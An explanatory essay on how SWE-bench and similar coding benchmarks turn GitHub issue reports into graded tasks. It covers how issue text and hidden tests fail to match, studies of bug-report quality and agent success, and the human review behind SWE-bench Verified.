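# Ambiguous issue reports and what coding benchmarks measure

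## How an issue report becomes a graded coding task

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading. AI companies publish the share of tasks each of their models gets right, and readers take that percentage as a measure of how well the model writes software. Many of the best-known benchmarks draw their tasks from the history of open-source projects, using problems that someone reported and a developer fixed. The model gets the original report and the code from before the developer's fix, and has to write its own fix that passes automated tests.

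An issue report only works as a coding task if it contains enough information for someone unfamiliar with the code. Many reports don't, because their writers were addressing colleagues who knew the code and could ask questions. The tests also often check for things that aren't in the report.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this kind of benchmark. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, found that later benchmarks generally use SWE-bench's procedure as their reference.

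An issue report is a message that describes a bug in a project's software or asks for a change. Users and developers of open-source projects post these reports on a public tracker, often on the hosting site GitHub. A developer who wants to act on a report opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the feature as a way of turning code changes into a conversation. After the discussion, the maintainers, who have the final say over the project's code, either merge the change or reject it.

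A pull request that fixes a bug usually contains a change to the program and a set of new or altered tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the result. SWE-bench uses the change to the program as the reference solution, called the gold patch, and uses the tests to grade the model's submission. These are called hidden tests because the model does not see them.

### From pull request to task

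Jimenez and colleagues narrowed the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python libraries, to 12 projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra system sympy. They collected 93,139 pull requests from these projects and kept 11,407 as candidates. Each candidate had been merged by the maintainers, resolved at least one issue and changed at least one test file. Scripts applied these criteria, for instance by searching the developer's description for phrases like "fixes #24".

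For each candidate, they restored the project's code repository to the version the developer had started from. A script then split the pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" in the path went into the hidden tests, and all other changes became the gold patch.

The task text came from the titles and bodies of the linked issues, joined end to end where there were several. The paper is less clear about comments. One passage of its appendix includes early comments in the text, while another describes a separate field of hints, which the experiments did not use. In both cases, the cut-off is the developer's first commit, because later comments might leak the solution. This precaution is sensible, but it also removes the part of the conversation in which developers and maintainers settle exactly what the change should do.

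Next the researchers ran the code. They installed the old version, added the pull request's tests and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. Comparing the two runs yields two useful kinds of test:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail before the gold patch and pass after it. They stand for the reported problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They catch a fix that breaks something else.

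Candidates had to install and run successfully and have at least one fail-to-pass test. The researchers also discarded any candidate whose first run produced the kind of error Python raises when a test uses a function that does not exist yet. They reasoned that names are arbitrary and that guessing one may be impossible even for a human developer.

After this filtering, 2,294 tasks remained, a fifth of the candidates and about one in forty of the original pull requests. Of these, 850 came from Django and 11 from flask, another web framework. The median task has a description of 140 words and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files. The gold patch usually changes about 15 lines in a single function. A task typically has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often determines whether a model is judged to have fixed the reported problem.

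The grading program applies the model's patch to the old code, runs the hidden tests, and counts the task as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A patch that fixes the reported bug but causes one pass-to-pass test to fail gets no credit. The resolve rate is the share of tasks solved.

Older benchmarks for automatic program repair gave the solver a test that exposed the bug. SWE-bench does not, and Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, rightly consider this more realistic, since developers rarely have such a test when a bug report first arrives. But it also means that the text of the issue report has to provide information that a test used to supply.

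Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best of the first scores, at 1.96%, with a keyword search choosing which files it saw. When the researchers instead gave it exactly the files that the gold patch edits, which they called "oracle" retrieval, it scored 4.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4, tested on a quarter of the tasks, scored 1.7% with oracle retrieval. An earlier version of the *SWE-bench* abstract led with the oracle figures, so both sets of figures are cited as the first scores.

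The same group then built SWE-agent, an agent, meaning a model placed inside software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. SWE-agent scored 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. Jiang and colleagues report that by 2026, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could resolve 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark. A few hundred impossible tasks make little practical difference when the best model solves 2% of a benchmark, but they could account for most of the unsolved tasks when it solves 80%.

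### What the authors claimed

Jimenez and colleagues wanted SWE-bench to measure whether models can do real software engineering, rather than write short functions as in earlier benchmarks. They concluded that it is "a faithful mirror of real world coding environments". They conceded that all the tasks are in Python and that passing the tests does not guarantee good code, since the models' patches were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

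No step in the construction checked whether the issue text was clear. According to the paper's ethics statement, the project recruited no human task workers for any part of the collection or evaluation. The filter for unguessable names addressed fairness, but it scanned error logs and didn't require anyone to read the issue. OpenAI later hired developers to review the tasks, and its guide for them, *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, states that the setup assumes the issue description is sufficiently well specified. In the standard procedure that Jiang and colleagues describe, a human check on clarity is still an optional last step.

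The validity of SWE-bench depends on that premise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as how far a score provides evidence about the thing one set out to measure. If SWE-bench has high validity as a test of fixing software, a model with a high resolve rate is good at fixing software, but if its validity is low, the resolve rate may be irrelevant or even misleading.

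### A sound task

Many tasks meet the assumption. Sympy has a function called `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` and included the code that triggers the crash and the error message, which shows that the function uses a variable named `kern` before assigning it a value. The hidden test passes the same string to `kernS` and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`.

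The case comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a 500-task subset that human reviewers had screened. A reviewer gave both the text and the test the best possible mark. Even this report leaves out the correct output, though no competent reader could be in doubt about it.

A model can also fail a sound task through its own mistake. One user of the documentation generator Sphinx reported that a section headed "Other Parameters" was formatted wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so the patch failed a hidden test that runs with the setting off. A benchmark should count this as a failure, because the model didn't need to be told that the setting could be off.

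### How text and tests come apart

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the agent completed the task. Issue text and hidden tests can fail to match in four main ways, each of which breaks one of these conditions.

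An **overly strict test** rejects correct fixes because it requires an unstated implementation detail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws class diagrams, take account of type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who did the work happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions it. A model can solve the user's problem completely and still fail, because the test file crashes before it checks anything. The 2023 filter was meant to remove exactly this kind of task, and it is unclear how this one got past it.

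Some tasks have **unstated requirements**, meaning that the tests check behaviour the task text does not ask for. Sympy's `nthroot_mod` function solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), looking for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The pull request that addressed this report also addressed two others, and its developer noted that the function now handled non-prime values of p. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the task text includes only the report about the missing root. Under the procedure in the SWE-bench paper, the text should have combined all three. OpenAI found that models often implement the fix described and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

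Both faults lower scores by counting good work as failure, but they don't lower every model's score equally. If a model's training data included the developers' own fix, a problem known as contamination, the model may have learned to write a function called `get_annotation`.

**Low-coverage tests.** A test can also check too little, so that incomplete or wrong fixes pass. The grading program runs only the test files that the pull request modified, and as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out, these need not cover everything a patch can affect. A model may break a feature whose tests are in another file and still pass. Even the `kernS` task, which is sound, has a little of this weakness, because the line the developer added tests only one string and a patch that treated that string as a special case would pass.

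People who know the code well sometimes include the fix in their bug report. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) documents tasks in which the issue description or the GitHub discussion contains the solution, so a model can pass by copying it. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is used to show. Developers also receive such reports and welcome them, so the tasks are realistic enough, but passing them is poor evidence that a model can find a bug and devise a fix by itself.

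Tests with low coverage and issue reports that contain the solution both raise a score. A single resolve rate can contain errors in both directions, and readers can't tell from the rate alone how large those errors are or whether they cancel out. A faulty benchmark may therefore understate or overstate what models can do.

### Ambiguous and underspecified

The difference between ambiguity and underspecification matters for deciding which tasks are unfair, though people often use the words interchangeably. A task's text is ambiguous if it allows more than one reasonable reading. A task is underspecified if neither its text nor its repository contains the information needed to pass the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* makes much the same distinction, noting that a developer can often resolve ordinary ambiguity, but not true underspecification, by studying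 nearby code and the project's conventions.

The pylint task has some of each. The user wanted to see "something like" `a : String` in the diagram, but the type hint in the example code was `str`, so it is unclear which of the two the diagram should print. A developer could look at how pyreverse prints other types and make a sensible choice. Working out such things is part of the job, and a benchmark may fairly test it. But looking through the repository would not reveal the name `get_annotation`, which did not exist there until the developer invented it.

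A reader can therefore judge whether a report is ambiguous from its text alone, but has to look at the tests too before calling the task underspecified. The pylint report was probably good enough for the people who received it. It would also make a fair task if the hidden tests ran pyreverse on the user's example and accepted any type name in the diagram that fit the project's conventions.

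## Why issue reports leave things out, and which omissions matter

Researchers studied incomplete bug reports long before anyone gave one to a language model. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008) surveyed people from three large open-source projects, Apache (best known for its web server), Eclipse (a programming environment) and Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser). They wrote to 872 developers who had each handled at least 50 bug reports, and to 1,354 people who had each filed at least 25 but were not developers on the project. They received 466 responses, 156 from developers.

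The questionnaire listed sixteen things a report can contain. Developers ticked the ones they had used, then chose up to three that had helped most. Of the developers who had used steps to reproduce a bug, 83% put them in their top three. The figure was 57% for stack traces, which list the functions that were running when a program failed, and 51% for test cases. It was only 22% for descriptions of what the program should have done, presumably because developers usually knew that already. Such descriptions matter more in a benchmark, where the model has to work out the right behaviour and hidden tests check what the program does after the fix.

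Most reporters said that they described what happened, what they had expected and how to reproduce it. Few supplied stack traces, code examples or test cases. The researchers ranked the sixteen items by how much they helped developers and by how often reporters provided them. The correlation between the two rankings was -0.035, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Reporters largely knew what developers needed, since their own ranking of it correlated with the developers' ranking at 0.839. But the useful items are hard to produce. Of the reporters who had provided a test case, 75% named it among the three most difficult items, and 51% of those who had provided steps to reproduce a bug said the same of the steps.

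In a survey, developers rated errors in the steps to reproduce a bug and incomplete information as the worst problems. One wrote, "The biggest causes of delay are not wrong information, but absent information." The survey covered only experienced reporters, so reports from ordinary users are probably worse.

Even an excellent report can leave out how to fix the bug. Three developers gave top marks to an Eclipse report about a tree menu that did not expand on a double click. The reporter included a short program that reproduced the fault and explained which part of it to switch off to make the fault disappear, but didn't say which part of Eclipse's own code was wrong or how to change it.

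*Detecting Missing Information in Bug Descriptions* (Chaparro, Lu and colleagues, 2017) found similar gaps, with reporters often omitting the observed behaviour, the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) adds that many GitHub projects cannot or do not enforce strict report templates.

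The issue reports in SWE-bench Verified have these gaps too, even though human reviewers screened its tasks. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) labelled the kinds of information in its 500 issue reports and classed 441 of them as bug reports. Of the bug reports, nearly all describe the faulty behaviour and 85% give steps to reproduce it, but a third don't state what should happen instead.

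AI tools may help reporters leave out less. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects and found AI involvement in 8.3% of those from the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% in 2024. Reports with AI involvement tend to be more complete, but the bugs in them are not necessarily more likely to be real. Maintainers confirmed a larger share of bugs when reporters had used AI to reproduce them, but not when reporters had used AI to write the report.

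### Where the missing details are

The missing information usually exists somewhere or is created later. Its location determines whether a benchmark can fairly require a model to find it.

Most reporters see what a program does wrong without seeing why. Some who answered the 2008 survey commented that they often could not tell which component contained the bug. In a longer journal version of the survey paper, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010) quote a developer on the big gap in knowledge between reporters who give the exact place to fix and those who just describe something odd. In SWE-bench Verified, Bruno and colleagues found 79 bug reports that point to a function, 62 that point to a line and 22 that point to a file. When a report doesn't give a location, a benchmark can fairly leave the model to find it, because the model has the code and tracing a symptom to its cause is a large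 part of fixing bugs.

Reporters can also be brief because developers can ask them for missing details, which a model that receives only the opening message cannot do. *Frequently Asked Questions in Bug Reports* (Breu, Premraj and colleagues, 2009) found 947 questions in a sample of 600 Mozilla and Eclipse reports. *Information Needs in Bug Reports* (2010), by the same researchers, concluded that users do more than simply report bugs. One developer in the 2008 survey also said that a vague report from a well-known reporter gets more attention than one from a stranger.

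Reporters cannot include details that do not exist yet. Developers choose the names of new functions and the wording of error messages while they work on the pull request, as they did with pylint's `get_annotation`. They may also decide to fix more than the reporter asked for. *XAgent* (2026), which presents an agent for resolving GitHub issues, notes that human developers typically find the underlying cause and write solutions that generalise beyond the reported problem. In one of its examples, three other agents failed because their patches left out a required warning.

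Even reporters who propose a fix often don't foresee what the developers will do. Bruno and colleagues compared 114 suggested fixes with the gold patches and judged that 68 described the complete solution, 29 described part of it, 13 proposed a different solution and four were misleading. Hidden tests come from the same pull request as the gold patch, so they can depend on any decision the developers made there. Even a model that programs well cannot infer an arbitrary name or message from the old code.

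Reporters replace other details with links. Mozilla stored crash data in a separate system, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that reporters often linked to an entry there instead of pasting the stack trace. In SWE-bench Verified, 205 of the 441 bug reports refer to something outside the report, such as another issue or a web page. Bruno and colleagues gave their agents network access but found only one run out of 8,649 in which an agent opened a resource mentioned in the report. The agents' odds of success were about half as high on reports with outside references. The links probably don't lower the odds themselves, and may be more common when the relevant discussion is spread across several places.

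One pull request may also resolve several issues, because users can run into the same defect in different ways and file separate reports. When Zimmermann and colleagues combined Eclipse reports with their duplicates, the number of stack traces per bug rose by about 180%. A single report may therefore hold only a fraction of the information the developer had. If the task text includes one report while the tests cover three, as with sympy's `nthroot_mod`, the model has to guess the requirements in the other two.

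### What coding agents need

Two studies from 2026 examined which omissions affect coding agents. *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) looked at how 27 features of issue reports related to the success of 87 agents on 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agents made 37,671 attempts, of which 47.7% succeeded, according to Vaughan's (2026) summary of the paper, which also lists the effect sizes.

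Bruno and colleagues ran mini-swe-agent, a simple agent that works only through typed commands, on the 441 bug reports. They used it with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and each model attempted each task three times. In their statistical analysis, they controlled for the length of the report, the size of the gold patch and a human estimate of the task's difficulty.

Both groups give their results as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is the odds with some feature divided by the odds without it. If an agent solves a task half the time without the feature, an odds ratio of 3.61 means it solves the task about 78% of the time with the feature, and an odds ratio of 0.49 means about 33%. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If a range includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

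| Feature of the report | Khatib and colleagues | Bruno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested fix | 3.61 (2.01–6.47) | As code: 3.97 (1.21–13.01); in words: 3.16 (1.41–7.07) |
| Way to reproduce the bug | Script: 2.52 (1.41–4.51) | Steps: 1.89 (0.70–5.12) |
| Name of the file to change | 2.33 (1.18–4.60) | 2.75 (0.66–11.52) |
| Greater length | 0.49 (0.35–0.68) | 0.64 (0.43–0.94) |

In both studies, suggested fixes help most. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both samples come from the same 500 tasks and must share at least 374 of them.

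The two studies seem to disagree about information for reproducing the bug, which human developers value above everything else. Khatib and colleagues found a clear benefit, but only from scripts that an agent can run. Steps in ordinary prose contributed little. Bruno and colleagues grouped scripts and prose together and found no statistically significant effect. If scripts help and prose doesn't, grouping them would dilute the effect. Their interval is also wide enough to include Khatib and colleagues' estimate. The two estimates for file names are even closer, but only 22 of the 441 bug reports name a file, which is too few for a precise answer.

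None of these figures proves that the text caused the success, because a reporter who can suggest a fix may have found an easy bug. To test the effect of the text itself, Bruno and colleagues took the 65 bug reports that contained every main kind of information and deleted one or more kinds at a time. They repaired any sentences that no longer made sense and ran the three models on every version, again three times each.

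Deleting the suggested fix multiplied the odds of success by 0.65. This means that having a suggested fix raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5, much less than the factor of three or four in the table. Some of the difference may come from easier bugs, and some may arise because the edited reports still included the bug's location. Deleting the location alone had no significant effect, but deleting both the location and the fix lowered the odds ratio to 0.42. The benefit of suggested fixes came mainly from complete ones, since success fell by 11% when the researchers removed a complete solution but did not change when they removed a partial one.

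An issue report helps an agent most when it includes the solution. For a reporter who wants the bug fixed, it makes sense to include it, but this is a problem for a benchmark that is supposed to test whether the agent can find the solution itself.

The two studies differ most on expected behaviour. When Bruno and colleagues deleted it together with the steps to reproduce, the odds ratio was 0.82, which was not statistically significant. Even in reports that had already lost the location and the suggested fix, deleting these two as well only lowered the ratio from 0.42 to 0.38. Khatib and colleagues removed text that the makers of SWE-bench Pro had added to its tasks, and found that two models depended on expected behaviour. One possible reason for the difference is that many bugs in SWE-bench Verified are obvious from the symptom. If a function crashes on valid input, nobody needs to explain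 that it shouldn't. Another is that the models had seen these well-known tasks in training and needed the text less.

Both studies also measure success with the hidden tests, so it is hard to say why a suggested fix helps. It may show the agent how to repair the code, or it may reveal an arbitrary choice that the tests happen to check. Bruno and colleagues labelled nine kinds of information that reporters wrote, but not whether a report contains the details needed to pass the tests. Their results show which omissions make a task harder for an agent, but identifying those that make it impossible requires comparing each report with its tests.

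### When the agent has to find the bug

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the issue report entirely, whereas some other benchmarks deliberately shorten it. Its 200 tasks come from real bug fixes in 200 open-source web applications. The agent gets the source code, a running copy of the application, a browser and one sentence that names an area of the product, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership."

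Focalboard is a tool for organising projects on shared boards. In the faulty version, a user can share a board with a colleague, but the board never appears in the colleague's sidebar. Reproducing the bug takes nine steps and two accounts, but the developers fixed it with a single function call.

The grading avoids the usual problems with names and implementation details because the grader never sees the code. The grader is a separate AI agent that opens the repaired application in a browser and follows written instructions to check that the bug is gone and that nearby features still work, so it can accept any fix that works for the user. When Yao and colleagues tested it on the faulty versions and on the developers' own fixes, its results were within one percentage point of perfect.

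The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, passed 59.0% of the tasks. The researchers then gave five of the agents a detailed description of the bug and of the expected behaviour:

| Model | Product area only | Bug described | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.5% | 96.5% | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.0% | 96.5% | 49.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 43.5% | 96.0% | 52.5 |
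| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.0% | 96.0% | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.0% | 96.0% | 61.0 |

Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of attempts without a description reached the feature that contained the bug, but only 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour. Some agents never performed the action that triggers it, and others saw the result but didn't recognise it as a fault. On the Focalboard task, Claude Opus 5 looked at the empty sidebar and decided it was intentional, because the project's existing tests did not require the sidebar to change. Once an agent had found the cause, it usually fixed the bug.

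The study's design partly explains the contrast. Yao and colleagues chose bugs that are hard to find but obvious once seen, and bugs that were harder to repair would presumably lower the 96%. The bug descriptions were also better than most issue reports, because their writers already knew the bug, the fix and the test.

Even so, the experiment shows how much a benchmark helps a model by supplying a description. Someone has already noticed the problem, decided that it is a fault and written down what goes wrong. A high resolve rate on SWE-bench is therefore evidence that a model can act on a report, but little evidence that it would have found the bug itself.

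The quality of the description also affects how well a benchmark can compare models. The five agents' scores spanned 16.5 percentage points when they had to find the bug and half a point when they had a full description. Ordinary issue reports fall in between. When they leave something out, part of the difference between two models' scores may come from how well each one guesses what the developers intended.

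## The 2024 human review that produced SWE-bench Verified

Xia, Deng and colleagues also checked SWE-bench tasks by hand in 2024, as OpenAI did. For *Agentless* (2024), they compared the issue reports with the developers' fixes for the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection that is cheaper to run. They wanted to know which kinds of task their program, also called Agentless, could solve. The program takes a model through fixed steps (find the faulty code, write several patches, pick one) instead of letting the model choose its own actions.

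They judged that 10.0% of the reports lacked necessary information. Some of these tasks required a specific function name or error message that the report didn't give. In others, the report outlined two possible solutions, but only one would pass the tests. A further 5.0% of reports proposed a solution that differed from the developers' fix and could mislead a model, and 4.3% contained the exact patch.

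According to the SWE-bench website, the makers of SWE-bench Lite excluded tasks whose tests check error messages, along with reports of fewer than 40 words, reports with images or external links, and fixes that change more than one file. Xia and colleagues noted that some tasks that depend on an error message got through anyway, much as pylint's `get_annotation` got through the 2023 filter for unguessable names.

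When they dropped the reports with missing information, misleading proposals or exact patches, 249 tasks remained. Scores hardly changed, and the ranking of programs stayed roughly the same. Agentless, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, went from solving 96 of 300 tasks (32.0%) to 84 of 249 (33.7%), so it had also solved 12 of the 51 dropped tasks. Since the reports for about 13 of those 51 included the exact patch, this is weak evidence of how often a model can pass a task that lacks information.

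Another option is to repair faulty tasks instead of dropping them. Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google did this in 2021 with Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python exercises introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. They had asked crowdworkers to write descriptions concrete enough for a person to turn into code without asking questions, but some were still ambiguous, such as "count the number of squares in a rectangle". The researchers reviewed part of the set by hand, rewrote or discarded the unclear problems, and ended up with 426 that they considered unambiguous and correctly tested.

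They then compared results on 100 problems that were in both versions. They had changed the text or tests of 71 of these. Their largest model solved 63 in the original version and 79 in the edited one, and two smaller models gained 10 and 13 percentage points. Chance explains a little of this, because about two of the largest model's 16 extra solutions were to unchanged problems. But the tasks were otherwise the same, so most of the improvement must have come from the editing.

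The MBPP result is more striking because the model could see the tests. One original question asked for a function to count the most common words in a dictionary, but its tests expected only the top four, in descending order. The model couldn't work this out from the tests, though a person could. SWE-bench hides its tests, so even a reader who is good at such inferences can't use them to work out what is expected.

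### The warning in scikit-learn-14520

In 2024, OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its risk assessments to track how well its models could work without supervision. Its staff suspected that the benchmark made models look weaker than they were. They saw three causes: tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue, unclear issue reports, and test environments so hard to set up that a correct fix could fail.

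Their example was a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. One of its tools, `TfidfVectorizer`, turns documents into numbers based on the words they contain. A user noticed that one of its methods accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it and always used `copy=False`. The user linked to the two relevant lines and ended the report by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?"

A developer could respond by making the option work, removing it, or deciding that the behaviour was intentional and only needed documenting. The scikit-learn developers left the option without effect and deprecated it, which means announcing that a later version will drop it. The hidden test calls the method with `copy=True` and requires a warning that starts with "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". The full message is 20 words long, and the developers settled on it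 in their pull request discussion, which the model cannot access.

A model that makes `copy` work fails, even though it has fixed what the user complained about. A model that chooses deprecation also fails unless it produces the same message. Accepting any deprecation warning would make the test less strict, but the task would still be unfair because the report doesn't ask for a warning. Someone would also have to add the decision to deprecate `copy` to the report.

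### How the reviewers worked

OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per person. OpenAI's own engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, which they used to test and train the candidates. The reviewers did not have to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study each codebase.

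OpenAI asked each reviewer to imagine an experienced engineer who has the issue text and the full codebase but cannot ask for clarification. Reviewers were not to follow links or read the discussion below the report, since a model would have neither. They then read the gold patch and the tests and decided whether every reasonable solution would pass. OpenAI warned them to look especially for function names, variable names and error messages that first appear in the gold patch. Reviewers rated both the issue and the tests on a scale from 0 to 3 and had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters.

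| Label | Issue text | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "well-specified and it is clear what is required for a successful solution" | "perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | "some blanks to fill in", but one sensible interpretation | Most correct solutions pass, but "some unusual solutions may be missed" |
| 2 | "vague and there is room for ambiguity" | "some perfectly reasonable solutions may be missed" |
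| 3 | "almost impossible to understand what you are being asked to do" | "too narrow/broad", or aimed at something other than the issue |

The scikit-learn task was the guide's example of a 2 for the text and a 3 for the tests. OpenAI treated labels of 0 and 1 as minor and labels of 2 and 3 as grounds for discarding a task.

The distinction between 1 and 2 therefore matters a great deal, and for the issue text it is a matter of judgement. If a report leaves open a choice that the project's conventions would settle, a reviewer who looks at the neighbouring code may see only one sensible interpretation and give it a 1, while a reviewer who looks only at the report may find it ambiguous and give it a 2. The scale does not record whether the project's conventions would resolve the ambiguity.

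Reviewers were told in the guide to get to know the pull request before reading the issue description. This order may have made them too lenient about the description, because people who already know the answer tend to find a vague question clearer than it is.

Reviewers also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the codebase, choosing among under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. If the report was too vague to work from, they were to assume that someone had clarified the goal, so the estimate was meant to measure difficulty separately from clarity. The last question was about any other major problem. This was the natural place to mention tests that wrong fixes could pass, because the scale for rating tests dealt with correct fixes that fail.

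For each question, OpenAI kept the most severe of the three reviewers' labels. It discarded a task if that label was 2 or 3 for either the text or the tests, or if a reviewer had reported another major problem, so any one reviewer could remove a task. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI included as many as possible of those estimated to take over an hour, then chose randomly from the rest to reach 500.

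The SWE-bench website describes SWE-bench Verified as a set of tasks with clear descriptions and correct tests that are solvable with the information given. This is slightly stronger than what the reviewers certified. A task could score 1 on both scales and still pass, so a passing task's description may have gaps, or its tests may reject an unusual but correct fix.

### What they found

OpenAI reported that 38.3% of the tasks had at least one severe label for the issue text and 61.1% had at least one for the tests. Filtering out tasks with these or other major problems removed 68.3% of the total, or about 1,160 of the 1,699.

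At least 31.1% of all tasks must have had severe labels for both the issue report and the tests, because otherwise the total would be higher than 68.3%. So at most 7.2% had an unclear issue report and acceptable tests. Between 23% and 30% had an issue report that all three reviewers accepted and tests that at least one of them rejected. If OpenAI had checked only the issue reports, it would have missed a large share of the tasks it considered unfair.

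One would expect this lopsided pattern, because an unclear report usually makes the tests unfair too, but a clear report can still come with an overly strict test. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a paper from Zhejiang University, gives an example from Django. The issue asked the developers to deprecate the template filter `length_is` in favour of `length`. That request is clear, but the hidden test also checks the exact text of the deprecation warning, and the reviewers marked the tests as inadequate.

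Such cases are not rare. In OpenAI's published labels, Aggarwal and Hu (2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*) found 112 discarded tasks for which all three reviewers rated the issue as clear, said that the tests might reject valid solutions, and recorded no other major problem.

### Letting any one reviewer remove a task

Reviewers agreed unanimously much less often that a text was underspecified than that the tests were inadequate. The Zhejiang researchers kept only the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed, then removed some doubtful labels by hand. That left 61 tasks with an underspecified text and 321 with inadequate tests. OpenAI's rule, which needed only one reviewer to flag a problem, gives about 651 and 1,038. So for roughly nine in ten of the texts that OpenAI counted as underspecified, at least one reviewer had thought the text was good enough.

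One reason OpenAI gave for keeping the most severe label is that one careful reviewer may notice a problem that two others missed, such as a test that imports a function not mentioned in the issue report. But the same rule also lets one reviewer's mistake remove a good task, and with three reviewers there are three chances for such a mistake.

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly flags a sound task 15% of the time, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The chance that all three accept a sound task is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%, so the benchmark loses 39% of its sound tasks. Suppose also that each reviewer notices a real fault 70% of the time. Different rules then have very different costs:

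| Reviewers needed to remove a task | Sound tasks lost | Faulty tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 39% | 3% |
| At least two | 6% | 22% |
| All three | 0.3% | 66% |

Both error rates are invented for the illustration. Real reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since they all read the same rubric and may misread the same confusing sentence. If their mistakes coincide, the "any one" rule removes fewer sound tasks and lets through more faulty ones than in the table.

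OpenAI knew about this drawback and called its filtering probably "overzealous". Strict filtering is easy to defend when 1,699 tasks are available and only 500 good ones are needed. But it means that the 68.3% of tasks removed is not an estimate of how many SWE-bench tasks are faulty, although people could easily read it that way. At the error rates in the table, the filtering would remove about the same share from a benchmark in which half the tasks were sound.

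*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) reused both the rubric and the strict rule. It turned the rubric into instructions for three language models and kept a task only if all three rated its text adequate, which removed a fifth of the 41,349 candidates.

### GPT-4o's score doubles

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified with several open-source programs. It did best with Agentless, resolving 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. OpenAI took this as confirmation that the original benchmark had underestimated what models could do.

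The two scores also give a rough idea of how GPT-4o did on the tasks that the review removed. If the kept tasks were typical of all those that passed the review, the original score is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

16 = 0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × *x*

The kept tasks contribute 10.5 of the 16 points. The other 5.5 must come from the removed tasks, so *x* is about 8. This means GPT-4o could solve about 8% of the tasks reviewers rejected, or around 93 of the 1,160, so those tasks cannot all have been impossible.

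This calculation assumes that the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are typical of all those that passed the review, which is fairly safe because only about 539 did. It also assumes that the 1,699 reviewed tasks represent the full benchmark, and they should do so well because OpenAI chose them at random. The 33.2% is less exact because it comes from a single run on 500 tasks. Sampling error alone gives it a margin of about four points either way, so *x* could be anything from 6% to 10%.

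The calculation also assumes that both scores come from the same version of Agentless and from equally reliable test environments. The assumption about test environments is the weakest, because OpenAI and the SWE-bench team built a new testing system during the review, partly to stop correct fixes from failing because of faulty set-up. If the 16% came from the older system, some of the rise did not come from the choice of tasks, and GPT-4o's real success rate on the removed tasks was higher than 8%.

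When a model passes a removed task, the task may have been sound, or the model may have guessed what the developers chose or seen their fix in training. If every removed task had been either impossible or exactly as easy as a kept one, 24% would have been solvable and 76% impossible. The solvable tasks were probably harder than the kept ones, in which case they made up more than 24%.

### Unfair tasks or hard ones

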